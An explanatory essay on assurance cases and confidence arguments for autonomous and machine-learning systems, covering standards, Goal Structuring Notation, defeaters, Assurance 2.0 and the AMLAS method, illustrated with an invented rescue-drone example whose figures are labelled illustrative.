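# Confidence Arguments for Autonomous Systems in Real-World Operation

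## What is an assurance argument, and what is it meant to establish?

An assurance argument is written reasoning from evidence about a system to the conclusion that the system is fit for a stated use. Engineers present the argument, with its evidence and assumptions, in an assurance case, or a safety case when the conclusion concerns safety. Companies that run nuclear plants and oil platforms have long had to write such cases. Researchers now want them for robots, vehicles and other machines that act without a person at the controls.

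The following example is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. A mountain rescue team has a small drone that flies a search pattern over moorland by itself. An onboard detector, trained on photographs, examines the camera's images. When it reports a person, the drone alerts an operator, who decides whether to send a party on foot. If the detector misses a walker, the team may rule out ground where somebody is lying injured. If it mistakes a sheep for a person, the party may walk for an hour in the wrong direction. Before the drone flies on a real search, somebody has to decide that it is good enough, and the developer has to give that person reasons.

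### The vocabulary

Much of the field takes its terms from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, a series of international standards. The current vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as good grounds for confidence that a claim holds or will hold. A claim is a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within stated limits. It can also include limits on uncertainty and on how long and under what conditions it applies.

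"The drone is good at finding people" is too vague to use as a claim. A usable claim (with an illustrative figure) would be that, until the next change to its software, the drone raises an alert for at least 90 in 100 people who pass through its camera's view, in daylight, over open moorland without snow. The daylight, terrain and lack of snow are part of the operating domain, which is the place, weather, traffic and task for which the developer claims the system is fit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems with physical bodies, lists more details that the top claim should specify, including the versions of the system and its model, the tools it carries, who has authority over it and how much risk is acceptable. The version matters because a claim that omits it also covers software that nobody has written yet.

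Evidence is the data an argument uses to support a claim, such as test results, inspections, simulations and audits. In ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the part of the series on assurance cases, each item of evidence also has a scope, an uncertainty (including how far to trust its source) and its own assumptions. A report on the drone's trial flights might cover two summer months, rely on counts made by the manufacturer's staff, and assume that volunteers lying in the heather look much like injured walkers from the air.

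An assumption is a statement that the author relies on without supporting it in the case. Context is the material a reader needs to interpret a claim, such as definitions, shared assumptions and references to documents like the system's specification. An assurance case brings these elements together. ISO/IEC/IEEE define it as an auditable artefact containing a convincing and sound argument for a claim, based on tangible evidence and within a given context. "Sound" is used in its logical sense, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises and every premise is true.

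### Why some industries moved from rules to cases

Older safety law prescribed what to build. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of Hartley Colliery, where in 1862 a broken pump beam blocked the only shaft and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two outlets for every seam. Such rules prevent a repeat of the last accident, but they help little with a design that fails in a new way, and they encourage companies to settle for compliance instead of studying their own hazards. In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens proposed that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Disasters at chemical plants in Flixborough and Seveso strengthened the case for this approach. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in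 the North Sea, killing 167 people, and the public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended safety cases for every offshore installation. Barrell (1992), then head of offshore safety at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, argued in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the operating company must do the analysis because only it can make its safety management work. The company must also demonstrate that its arrangements are adequate, whereas under the existing rules for onshore plants it only had to provide information. From the end of November 1995 it was unlawful to run an installation in British waters without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

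According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, but much changed after Piper Alpha besides the introduction of safety cases. In HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. Managers generally liked the concept but complained about the paperwork. This evidence is consistent with the view that safety cases help, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of the disaster itself.

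Prescriptive guidance also has a strong record where systems change slowly. Rushby observed in 2015 that no serious airliner incident had been traced to software that departed from its requirements, although faulty requirements had caused some. The industry's guidance lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not explain why meeting them should be enough. Experience with conventional aircraft makes up for the missing explanation. A new kind of autonomous machine has no comparable history, so its developer has to supply the reasoning.

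### Goal Structuring Notation

Early safety cases were written as prose, and readers struggled to follow them. Engineers at the University of York who studied industrial safety cases in the 1990s had to annotate and cross-reference the text before they could see the argument. York had by then begun work on Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which addresses this problem by displaying the argument as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body of practitioners, now maintains GSN.

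In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a goal is a rectangle that holds a claim. A strategy is a parallelogram that describes the reasoning connecting a goal to the goals beneath it, and a solution is a circle that refers to an item of evidence. A context element gives the background for reading a goal or strategy. Solid-headed arrows mean "supported by", and hollow-headed arrows mean "in the context of". No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point, because a claim would then support itself.

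A small part of the search drone's case, again with illustrative numbers, needs five elements:

- Goal 1: in its operating domain, the drone raises an alert for at least 90 in 100 people who pass through its camera's view.
- Context 1: the operating domain is open moorland in daylight, with no lying snow and wind below 10 metres per second, searched from a height of 40 metres with detector version 3.2.
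- Strategy 1: argue from detection in trials to detection on real searches.
- Goal 2: in trial flights across the operating domain, the drone raised an alert for at least 90 in 100 volunteers in view.
- Solution 1: the trial report, which records 200 passes over volunteers and 188 alerts.

A hollow arrow runs from Goal 1 to the context. Solid arrows run from Goal 1 to the strategy, from the strategy to Goal 2, and from Goal 2 to the trial report. The notation does not allow evidence to be attached directly to a strategy, so the author has to state in Goal 2 what the report is supposed to show before citing it.

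The report supports Goal 2 almost directly, since 188 alerts in 200 passes is 94%. The step from Goal 2 to Goal 1 is much weaker, because volunteers lie where the organisers put them, while a lost walker may have crawled under bracken in a dark coat. The diagram shows this gap but doesn't close it; as SCSC warn, drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. A full case would also need branches on false alerts, flight control, loss of radio contact and what the operator does with an alert.

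### How much an argument can establish

The definition of an assurance case requires a sound argument. Taken literally, this requirement can't be met, because nobody can test every path through even a moderately large program or know everything about the place where a system will work. Rushby therefore describes the arguments in use as inductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion but do not prove it. There is no agreed method for judging how strong the support is.

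Rushby's remedy is to require every step from claim to claim to follow by strict logic, so that the only doubt left is whether the evidence supports the lowest claims. The drone's developer would then have to add a goal, that walkers on real searches are no harder to detect than the volunteers were, and find evidence for it. This seems a useful discipline, though a demanding one. Rushby called the proposal radical and left open whether it would be feasible.

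The 2022 part of the ISO/IEC/IEEE series takes a more modest view. Uncertainty can enter through the inference, the context or the evidence, and the author should present the claim as established only to a stated level of confidence that matches the risk. Some authors defend that level in a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe the safety argument. On this view, a good case for the drone entitles a reader to rely on the drone for certain searches, knowing roughly how much doubt remains.

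### Trustworthiness, trust and two kinds of reader

Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system merits reliance for a stated use, while trust is a person's attitude towards relying on it. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues point out in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (2026) that people may avoid a trustworthy system because they cannot assess it, or depend on an untrustworthy one. Asking users how much they trust a system will not establish how trustworthy it is, because they may misperceive this, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cautions.

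Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written at the US Institute for Defense Analyses, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that, when used correctly, it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and that the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly. Tate supports the last condition with the example of AI systems for reading medical images, which helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, the systems raised costs without improving detection and some patients fared worse, which tests of the software alone would not have revealed.

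Two audiences need different things from the evidence about a system. The first is the reviewer who decides whether the system may operate at all, such as a buyer or a government regulator. ISO/IEC/IEEE call this reviewer the approval authority. For the drone, the reviewer reads the case before the first real search and gives a verdict on a version of the system and an operating domain. The second audience is the operator, who has perhaps half a minute to decide about a single alert.

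The trial report answers much of the reviewer's question but little of the operator's, which is whether a particular alert is worth a walk across the moor. The detection rate doesn't include false alerts from sheep and boulders, so a detector that finds 94 in 100 people may still raise 19 false alerts for every true one (an illustrative figure). The operator will seldom understand the detector well enough to judge an alert from first principles. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when its complexity makes a complete understanding impractical. The rescue team should want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the drone actually performs.

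Tate concludes that developers cannot simply build trust into a system. The authority needs justified confidence, which comes from evidence and argument. The operator needs to rely on the system appropriately, which also depends on the interface, training and familiarity. The limits of the assurance case matter to both. ISO/IEC/IEEE expect training and operator aids to include those limits, so if the trials never included snow, the operator's instructions should make that clear.

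### What makes autonomous systems hard to argue about

The drone works in an open environment. A developer can list most of the conditions a factory pump will meet, but on a moor, light, vegetation, clothing and posture combine in endless ways, and a trial samples only some of them. Every safety argument has to cover a potentially infinite range of circumstances with finite effort. A larger share of that range is unfamiliar for the drone, and the written operating domain may omit a condition that matters because nobody thought of it.

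Its detector also learned from data. Conventional assurance of critical software traces requirements through specifications to code, with checks at each level. No engineer wrote the detector's rule for telling a walker from a sheep, so reviewers cannot trace it this way. Máté and colleagues note that learned components often trade interpretability for performance, so a reviewer depends more on tests and on the quality of the data.

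Nor is anyone continuously in control. A claim in the case that the operator will catch errors would be weak, because people are poor at watching a machine that rarely needs them. Tate denies that a self-driving car can be trustworthy if it sometimes demands sudden, decisive action from a driver after hours of boredom. The drone's operator has a further handicap, since they can reject a false alert on the screen but get no alert at all when the drone misses a walker.

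Finally, the software keeps changing. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the detector on winter photographs and issues version 3.3. The trial report describes version 3.2, and retraining can make a detector worse at things it used to do well, so Goal 1 now needs new trials or an argument that the old ones still apply. Máté and colleagues report wide agreement that systems which learn and adapt need verification throughout their lives, whereas classical systems could rely on one-time certification. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires the case to specify which changes or observations call for restricting the system or validating it again. The standards address this only partly. ISO/IEC/IEEE call for an update to the case whenever a change in the design, the environment or the use affects its context or assumptions, but their 2025 vocabulary expressly excludes the assurance of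 services operated and managed on an ongoing basis.

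## How does a confidence argument differ from the safety argument it supports?

The safety argument gives reasons to think that the system's hazards are under control, while the confidence argument explains why the evidence and reasoning behind that conclusion deserve belief. For example, the search drone's trial report records 188 alerts in 200 passes over volunteers (illustrative figures). A careful reviewer will want to know who counted those alerts, whether the aircraft carried detector version 3.2, and why lost walkers should be as easy to see as volunteers. The answers belong in the confidence argument.

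### Why one argument became two

In 2011 developers usually combined safety and confidence reasoning in a single argument. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, blamed this habit for several common faults. Developers tended to include anything that might be relevant to safety, which is almost everything, and added material "just in case". The argument grew so large that a missing step was easy to overlook and readers lost track of which evidence reduced which risk.

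Under the proposed remedy, every goal in the safety argument must be a claim about the system, its parts or their properties, and must have a place in the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. Test reports and other products of development may appear there only as evidence or context. Claims about those products, including the test plan, analysis tools and version control, go in the confidence argument. For the drone, the safety argument would include "the aircraft returns home if it loses radio contact", while the confidence argument would include "the people who counted the alerts followed a written procedure".

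The two arguments are harder to separate than the rule suggests. The paper that gives the rule includes the goal that stress testing demonstrates that a component can tolerate its operating forces, which is a claim about the test as much as the component. Goal 2 of the drone's case, which concerns its performance in trial flights, is similarly borderline.

### Assurance claim points

An arrow between two elements of an argument represents an assertion that usually isn't written down. Hawkins and colleagues mark the arrow with a small black rectangle, called an assurance claim point, and attach a confidence argument to it. They distinguish three kinds of assertion.

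An asserted inference links a goal to the strategy or goals beneath it. For the drone, the author asserts that detecting volunteers in trials is enough to conclude that it will detect people on real searches. An asserted context links a goal or strategy to background material. The author asserts that "open moorland in daylight", with its limits on wind and snow, correctly describes where the team will search. An asserted solution links a goal to an item of evidence, and here the author asserts that the trial report is good enough to establish Goal 2.

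A confidence argument needs to show that the safety argument's context and evidence are both free from error (integrity) and appropriate, since an accurate report can still be about the wrong thing. Hawkins and colleagues list the two separately because integrity is generally easier to argue, and an author might otherwise defend only that.

At each claim point, the confidence argument has to persuade a sceptical reader of three things:

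- there are grounds for thinking that the assertion is probably true;
- the author has identified the assurance deficits, which are the gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence;
- the deficits that remain are too small to cause concern.

A deficit is something relevant to the safety argument that nobody has checked. Suppose a developer claims that a program always returns a value, but has never analysed the code for infinite loops. The analysis might support the claim or disprove it. To accept a deficit like this, the developer must argue either that contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or that the rest of the safety argument depends little on the claim. If neither is true, Hawkins and colleagues suggest reducing the deficit by changing the design, limiting how people use the system, adding an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or gathering more evidence for the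 confidence argument. Removing every deficit is rarely possible, so they want the effort spent on each one to reflect its risk. They assess confidence qualitatively and leave numerical measures to others.

An imaginary insulin pump serves as a test case for the method. The top level of its safety argument covers five hazards, from low blood sugar to electric shock, and that level alone has five claim points. One concerns the strategy of arguing hazard by hazard. The other four concern the design documents, the list of hazards, the description of patients and settings, and the definitions of terms such as "routine use". The confidence argument for the design documents covers the possibility that a word processor corrupted the text. This deficit is judged acceptable because nobody has reported such a fault in the software and because tests of the finished pump would expose an error in its documents.

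A patient might also alter the pump so that it no longer matches the documents. Hawkins and colleagues answer that there are no reports of tampering and that the pump's own checks would very probably detect it and raise an alarm. The lack of reports seems to be weak evidence, since a patient who tampers with a pump has little reason to report it, so the answer depends mostly on the pump's checks. A lower-level claim point, on the definition of a "commanded" dose, raises the question of whether a dose counts as commanded if an attacker orders it over Bluetooth.

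### A confidence argument for the drone's trial report

Suppose the drone's developer wants to defend the claim that "the test results show that the detector finds people". The details and numbers that follow are illustrative.

The claim point is on the link between Goal 2 and the trial report. The grounds for belief are that the flights followed a written plan, a camera on the ground filmed every pass, and the aircraft stamped each image with the detector's version number. To look for deficits, the developer asks a member of the rescue team and an engineer from another company to review the trial and list everything that could make the report wrong or irrelevant, and they find four deficits.

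| Deficit | Could contrary evidence exist? | What depends on it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's staff counted the alerts | Quite possibly, since they may have counted late alerts as successes | Nine wrong counts would take the rate below 90% | An outside observer recounts all 200 passes |
| Some flights may have used an older detector | Unlikely, given the version stamps | The report would describe a different system | Accept |
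| Some volunteers moved, though an injured walker may lie still | Yes, the film shows movement in ten passes | Those ten passes may have been too easy | Recalculate without them |
| All the flights took place in June and July | Likely, because winter light is low and bracken turns brown | Goal 2 covers the whole operating domain | Not acceptable as it stands |

The observer finds three alerts that came too late to count, which leaves 185 detections in 200 passes, or 92.5%. The drone had detected the volunteer in all ten passes with movement, so excluding those passes leaves 175 in 190, or 92%. Goal 2 is still met after both corrections, but by a smaller margin.

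The fourth deficit needs one of the four remedies. The manufacturer could add a thermal camera. The rescue team could agree to use the drone only in summer, which would change Context 1 and narrow the claim in Goal 1. The developer could run the detector on film from other teams' winter searches, or fly new trials in January. The summer restriction requires nothing to be built and can start at once, so a sensible team might begin with it and lift it after the winter flights.

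Even a perfect defence of the report would establish only that the drone detected volunteers. The everyday phrase "finds people" implies more, and the step from volunteers to lost walkers needs its own confidence argument at the inference between Goal 2 and Goal 1. The whole conclusion depends on that inference, and contrary evidence is easy to imagine. The developer would need new evidence, such as trials in which volunteers dress like past casualties and lie where the team found them. A more thorough audit of the report would not provide this. Because the detector learned from photographs, a full case would also have to defend its training data.

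### Defeaters, and counting the doubts removed

The four deficits came from asking people to think of reasons for doubt. *Eliminative Induction* (2013), by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, builds a method on finding such reasons. It calls them defeaters and sorts them by the part of the argument they attack. Suppose someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater contradicts the conclusion (Tweety is a penguin). An undermining defeater attacks the evidence (Tweety is actually a bat). An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but attacks the inference from it to the conclusion (Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still too young to fly).

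For the drone, a 70% detection rate in real searches would rebut Goal 1. Proof that the trial flights used an older detector would undermine the trial report. Evidence that the volunteers all wore orange jackets would undercut the inference, because the drone could have detected all of them and still miss a walker in brown.

Goodenough and colleagues hold that confidence in a claim grows only as people eliminate reasons to doubt it. A successful test means nothing by itself until somebody says which doubt it removes. Authors draw a "confidence map" in which each claim has its defeaters beneath it, followed by the evidence against those defeaters, and then the defeaters of that evidence. The result is a count written i|n, where n is the number of defeaters at the ends of the branches and i is how many the author has eliminated. Their worked example concerns the claim that the markings on a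 medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review and logs with no user errors. Six defeaters remain at the ends of the branches:

- the experts reviewed an out-of-date design;
- their review process was deficient;
- the logs were inaccurate;
- there were too few trials;
- the users were untypical;
- the conditions of use were untypical.

The map treats the first four as eliminated, so confidence is 4|6, read as "four out of six" and not as a fraction.

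BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes one use of this method, known as eliminative argumentation. The company asks engineers to argue that a system is unsafe, so that the human tendency to look for confirmation helps them find faults. This is the company's account of its own practice, but the psychology is plausible.

The count is much more doubtful than the list. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, traces the count to Francis Bacon, who held that a general rule earns support by surviving in many kinds of circumstance, not by passing the same test repeatedly. On this view, a few passes in January would strengthen the case for flying the drone in winter, but another 200 summer passes would not. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later turned the idea into a ranking. Researchers in a field rank their tests,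 starting with the circumstances most likely to expose a false hypothesis, and each test includes all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes the third test therefore has better support than one that passes only the second, though nobody can say how much better.

Goodenough and colleagues drop the ordering and count every defeater as one. Graydon, who co-wrote the 2011 proposal for separate arguments, objects that defeaters differ enormously in importance. Testing the wrong version of the software could make a report worthless, but hardly anyone would worry that a random memory error might corrupt the report while somebody is typing it. Yet each adds one to the total. The count also depends on how finely the author divides the doubts. Graydon cites an example from Goodenough and colleagues' work in which the same uncertainty comes out as 1|2 or 3|4.

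The drone's case has the same problem. Suppose its four defeaters are miscounting, the wrong version, the lack of winter flights and the difference between volunteers and walkers. The recount and the check of version stamps settle the first two, so confidence is 2|4. If the author splits the version doubt into separate doubts about the detector and the camera's software, and the stamps settle both, confidence becomes 3|5 even though nobody has learned anything new about the drone.

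Goodenough and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that the denominator matters little and that readers should look at the doubts still open. They also expect developers to leave out trivial defeaters. Graydon replied that two honest analysts may still divide the same doubts differently, and knew of no published study that had validated the count. Under either way of counting, the open doubts in the drone's case are about winter and real walkers, and naming them helps a reviewer more than giving the number. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of assurance case, ties confidence to both the number and severity of the defeaters an author has dealt with.

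### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly from Rushby's earlier proposal that every step between claims should follow by strict logic. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they argue that if a set of claims only "strongly suggests" a conclusion, either the reasoning is wrong or a claim is missing, and the missing claim might conceal a safety flaw.

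They close such gaps mainly with side-claims, each of which states the condition under which a step in the argument is valid. For example, when an author argues that a system is safe because each listed hazard is under control, the side-claim is that the list is complete and that the author has considered the hazards in combination. Logically, the side-claim and the subclaims together imply the parent claim. In the drone's case, one side-claim would be that lost walkers resemble the volunteers. The author must support it with evidence or explicitly mark it as an assumption, and anyone may attach a defeater to it.

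Bloomfield and Rushby treat evidence in two stages. The person making the argument first claims "something measured", for example that observers confirmed 185 alerts in 200 passes, and then argues from it to "something useful", such as the detector's ability to find people. They illustrate the danger of skipping a stage with a Second World War case. American aircraft returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed more armour. But aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back to be measured, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes.

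The standard for the finished argument is indefeasible justification, which means that its author has considered the possibilities so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the conclusion. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. Alice sees a clock that reads two and correctly believes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but her justification is defeasible because she never considered that the clock might be faulty.

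Defeaters test whether an argument meets this standard. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), when a reviewer attaches a defeater, the claim it affects becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. If investigation confirms the defeater, the developer must change the argument and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw as an insignificant residual risk. If investigation refutes it, the original claims are restored and the defeater stays on file for later readers who have the same concern. An author can refute a defeater by attaching a second one to it, but the second must raise a new consideration rather than simply deny the first.

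"Unsupported" is deliberately weaker than "false". If the drone had done badly in trials, the developer would have no case for claiming that it does well on real searches, but the drone might still do well on them.

A defeater may also show that a claim was too vague. Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an electrician who argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A colleague objects that any of them could soon fail. The electrician then has to say how long the light should last, and the revised case needs evidence that the parts will keep working for that long as well as evidence that they work now.

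Some doubts always remain, so Assurance 2.0 grades them by risk. The developer must remove or reduce any doubt whose risk is significant on its own. Minor doubts can stay if their number and combined severity are manageable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved warnings from an automated code check might be acceptable, but 100 would not be. Negligible doubts can stay even in large numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the most advanced AI models, adds a category for doubts about surroundings that the developer cannot control. Weather on the moor would be an example.

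Assurance 2.0 differs from the 2011 proposal in where it puts the reasons for confidence. Rushby prefers to weigh "confidence building" evidence together with the evidence it supports. Test results, for instance, are only as good as the rule for deciding whether each test succeeded, so an assessor should judge the two together. The recount of the drone's alerts would therefore go in the same step of the argument as the trial report.

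### Where does the regress stop?

A confidence argument also rests on evidence. The developer trusts the trial report because an outside observer recounted the alerts, but then needs a reason to trust the observer. A certificate of training might help, but then somebody has to trust the certificate. Demanding confidence in every piece of evidence would require an infinite series of arguments.

Hawkins and colleagues stop developing the argument when no reasonable observer would deny that an item offers positive evidence for the claim above it. Goodenough and colleagues concede that people can always raise more doubts, and find that this disturbs most newcomers. In practice, they say, every safety case stops somewhere, and a confidence map shows where so that a reviewer can challenge that choice. Bloomfield and Rushby stop at indefeasibility, when the case's developers are sure that no remaining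 doubt could change the decision.

All three replies end in human judgement, but doubts usually matter less the further down the argument they occur. If the observer who recounted the drone's alerts was a little careless, one or two counts might change, but six more would have to be wrong before the rate fell below 90% (these figures are also illustrative). The developer can therefore stop there without proving that the observer is reliable.

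It would be a more serious mistake to stop early on a branch that the whole conclusion depends on, such as whether the volunteers resemble walkers, or to overlook a weakness that several branches share. Hawkins and colleagues want authors to check the complete confidence argument for shared weaknesses, because two lines of evidence add little to each other if both could be wrong for the same reason. The drone's manufacturer wrote the software that stamps the version number and employed the staff who first counted the alerts, so a reviewer might want at least one check from somebody else.

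Judgement can also be biased. Rushby reports that the main objection to assurance cases is that their authors look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence, and recommends vigorous review by several people with different points of view. No stopping rule can replace this review, because an author who wants to finish will easily conclude that no reasonable observer could object.

### Does splitting the case make it easier to review?

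Hawkins and colleagues say that, in their preliminary experience, the arguments were clearer and the core safety argument was smaller. They report no measurements and no test in which reviewers looked for faults in both kinds of case. A smaller core is expected because the method moves material out of it.

The total amount of argument may well grow. Hawkins and colleagues' pattern for defending a single item of evidence contains nine claims before the author has written anything about a particular deficit. The drone's small argument has only five elements, but it has three links that need defending. Hawkins and colleagues accept that defending every assertion may be impractical in large cases, and they would prioritise those behind the most important reductions in risk. They also warn that any decision to leave something out needs care.

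A reviewer of a divided case also has to move between two documents. The confidence argument makes little sense by itself, because whether a deficit is acceptable often depends on how much other evidence the safety argument contains. But the claim points give the reviewer a list of places to look for a defence, which a single long argument doesn't provide, so a missing defence is easy to notice.

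Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, propose another way to reduce the bulk, which is to keep specialist reasoning out of the argument. In one example they discuss, a father must decide whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. An argument could cite Tim's licence, accident record, reputation and current state of mind, and then explain at length why those four factors are enough. They would have experts on young drivers write and review that explanation separately, so that the argument could refer to it and show only that it applies to Tim. A rescue team could likewise use a general study of where lost walkers lie and what they wear. This makes the argument shorter, but somebody still has to check the study and whether it fits the case.

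Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the best ways to raise and manage defeaters still need evaluation, so there is little evidence that either approach helps reviewers. The case for separation is strongest where a few links account for most of the risk and the author identifies them. A reviewer with one afternoon to assess the drone could then skip the version stamps and check whether the results from volunteers hold for lost walkers.

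## How is the argument built when a component has learned from data?

The search drone's detector learned from photographs, so reviewers cannot trace it from requirements to code. An argument about the detector therefore has to address three problems.

A component that learns from data has no complete specification. Nobody can describe in pixels every way a person might look from 40 metres up, in any coat or posture, even half under bracken. Developers use machine learning so they can supply labelled examples instead of a rule. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified.

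A reviewer can also learn almost nothing by inspecting the detector, because a neural network stores what it has learned in a very large number of numerical weights. Finally, test images only sample the operating domain. A tester of ordinary software can often argue that one test represents many similar inputs because they all follow the same path through the code. This argument is weak for neural networks, because a change to an image too small for a person to notice can completely alter the output.

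Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same image, so its errors are systematic. The detector's failure probability is the share of images it gets wrong in service, which depends on the surroundings as well as the network. If the drone moves from short grass to deep heather, the detector's failure rate can rise even though the software hasn't changed.

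### What a test result contributes to a claim

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, made an early attempt to deal with these problems. The group came from the engineering company Bosch and the University of York, and its subject was self-driving cars. It started from an ideal claim, that the trained model gives the specified answer for every possible input. Because nobody has the full specification, the group replaced it with a safety contract. The contract contains assumptions (A) about the operating domain and the rest of the system, and guarantees (G) that the model's output must meet. For a model M and inputs i from the domain I, the claim becomes:

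For every i in I, if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds.

For the drone, the assumptions would include daylight and no snow on the ground, and the guarantee might be that the detector reports any person in the image. Testers can also use the formula to search for an image that satisfies the assumptions but violates the guarantee.

No real detector meets its guarantee every time, so Burton and colleagues require only that the probability of meeting it exceeds a target, the "contract performance". The developer cannot measure this probability directly, but can take a sample of inputs, s, and calculate a measurement E(s), such as the proportion of tests passed. The case then depends on an implication:

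If E(s) exceeds the measurement target, then the probability of meeting the guarantee exceeds the contract performance.

Suppose, for illustration, that the drone's measurement target is to find 92% of volunteers and its contract performance is to find 90% of people on real searches. The corrected trial result of 92.5% meets the measurement target. It doesn't support the claim that meeting this target implies the contract performance, which needs a confidence argument.

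Burton and colleagues mark six assurance claim points, the links that need such an argument. Two concern the surrounding system: whether the assumptions are valid, and whether the guarantees are strong enough to keep the whole system safe. The other four concern the training process, the training data, the test data and the performance evidence. For the test data and performance evidence, the developer has to answer four questions:

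- Could this sample reveal the faults that matter?
- Does it represent the operating domain?
- Does the measurement correlate with performance under the contract?
- Does the result extend to the whole domain, including failures whose causes nobody has thought of?

### The pedestrian detector

Burton and colleagues applied these questions to a network that detects pedestrians in street photographs. Its requirements set a minimum size in pixels and limits on missed detections per frame, false detections per frame, and position errors. They concentrated on the requirement to detect partly hidden people, such as those behind street furniture or a pushchair. The usual evidence would be a pass rate on a test set that includes some partly hidden people.

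To find out what a pass rate might not show, they trained a small network called SqueezeNet on CityPersons, a public collection of street photographs. They then looked at its feature maps, grids of numbers that record where the network has found a particular pattern in the image. They traced activity in the maps back to the pixels and identified maps that seemed to respond to the lower half of the body. They checked this on 383 images from Munich, counting a map as active if its average value was higher over the lower body than over the whole image. Then they masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian and repeated the measurement.

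The ten maps they list were active in 80 to 85% of cases when the lower body was visible, but in only 5 to 25% after masking. The largest fall was from 84.63% to 5%. The network had evidently learned features tied to the lower body, and a count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed this. The network could therefore score well on a test set with few people hidden from the waist down, even though its dependence on the lower body had not been tested. Burton and colleagues use the result as evidence against the claim that an ordinary test set can reveal the faults that matter.

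This is fairly weak counter-evidence. The researchers chose the maps for their response to the lower body, so a fall after masking was to be expected. They do not report how many more pedestrians the network missed. In the masked photograph they print, the network still detects the woman, though it also mistakes a road sign for a person. But the method is useful for finding defeaters. If a similar analysis showed that the drone's detector responds mainly to bright rucksacks, the developer would know to fly trials without them.

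Burton and colleagues also judged two common kinds of evidence by the four questions. Test sets reveal realistic faults, but they tend to share the biases of the training data and contain few rare cases. Robustness analysis searches for small changes to an image that would make the network misclassify it. The search can be exhaustive around one image, but people must choose which images to analyse, and Burton and colleagues could see no clear way to extend the result to the whole domain. They concluded that existing methods gave evidence "of only limited value" for a safety case, and that the industry had not agreed on which methods to combine.

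Later researchers have tried to supply what was missing. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which is about cars driven by models that combine vision, language and action, notes a further case for pedestrian detection at crossings and several methods that cover a component's whole development. The most widely used of these methods seems to be AMLAS.

### The six stages of AMLAS

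The University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) as guidance in 2021. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a later account with a worked example. Under AMLAS, the developer builds the argument alongside the component, filling in a GSN template at each stage and returning to earlier stages when a later one exposes a problem.

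| Stage | Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the system places on it, in a defined environment | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the system and environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements on the model capture those safety requirements | Expert review; simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough | A justified data specification; checks on each data set |
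| 4. Training | The type of model, its settings and the development process suit the requirements | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data its developers have not used | Independent tests; mathematical proofs of limited properties |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets the requirements on its real hardware and in service | Integration tests; recorded assumptions; plans for monitoring |

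The worked example is a car's stop-sign detector. At the first stage, the safety requirements are that it detects a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, reports a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The second stage turns these into a required mean average precision of at least 0.90, a standard measure that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors.

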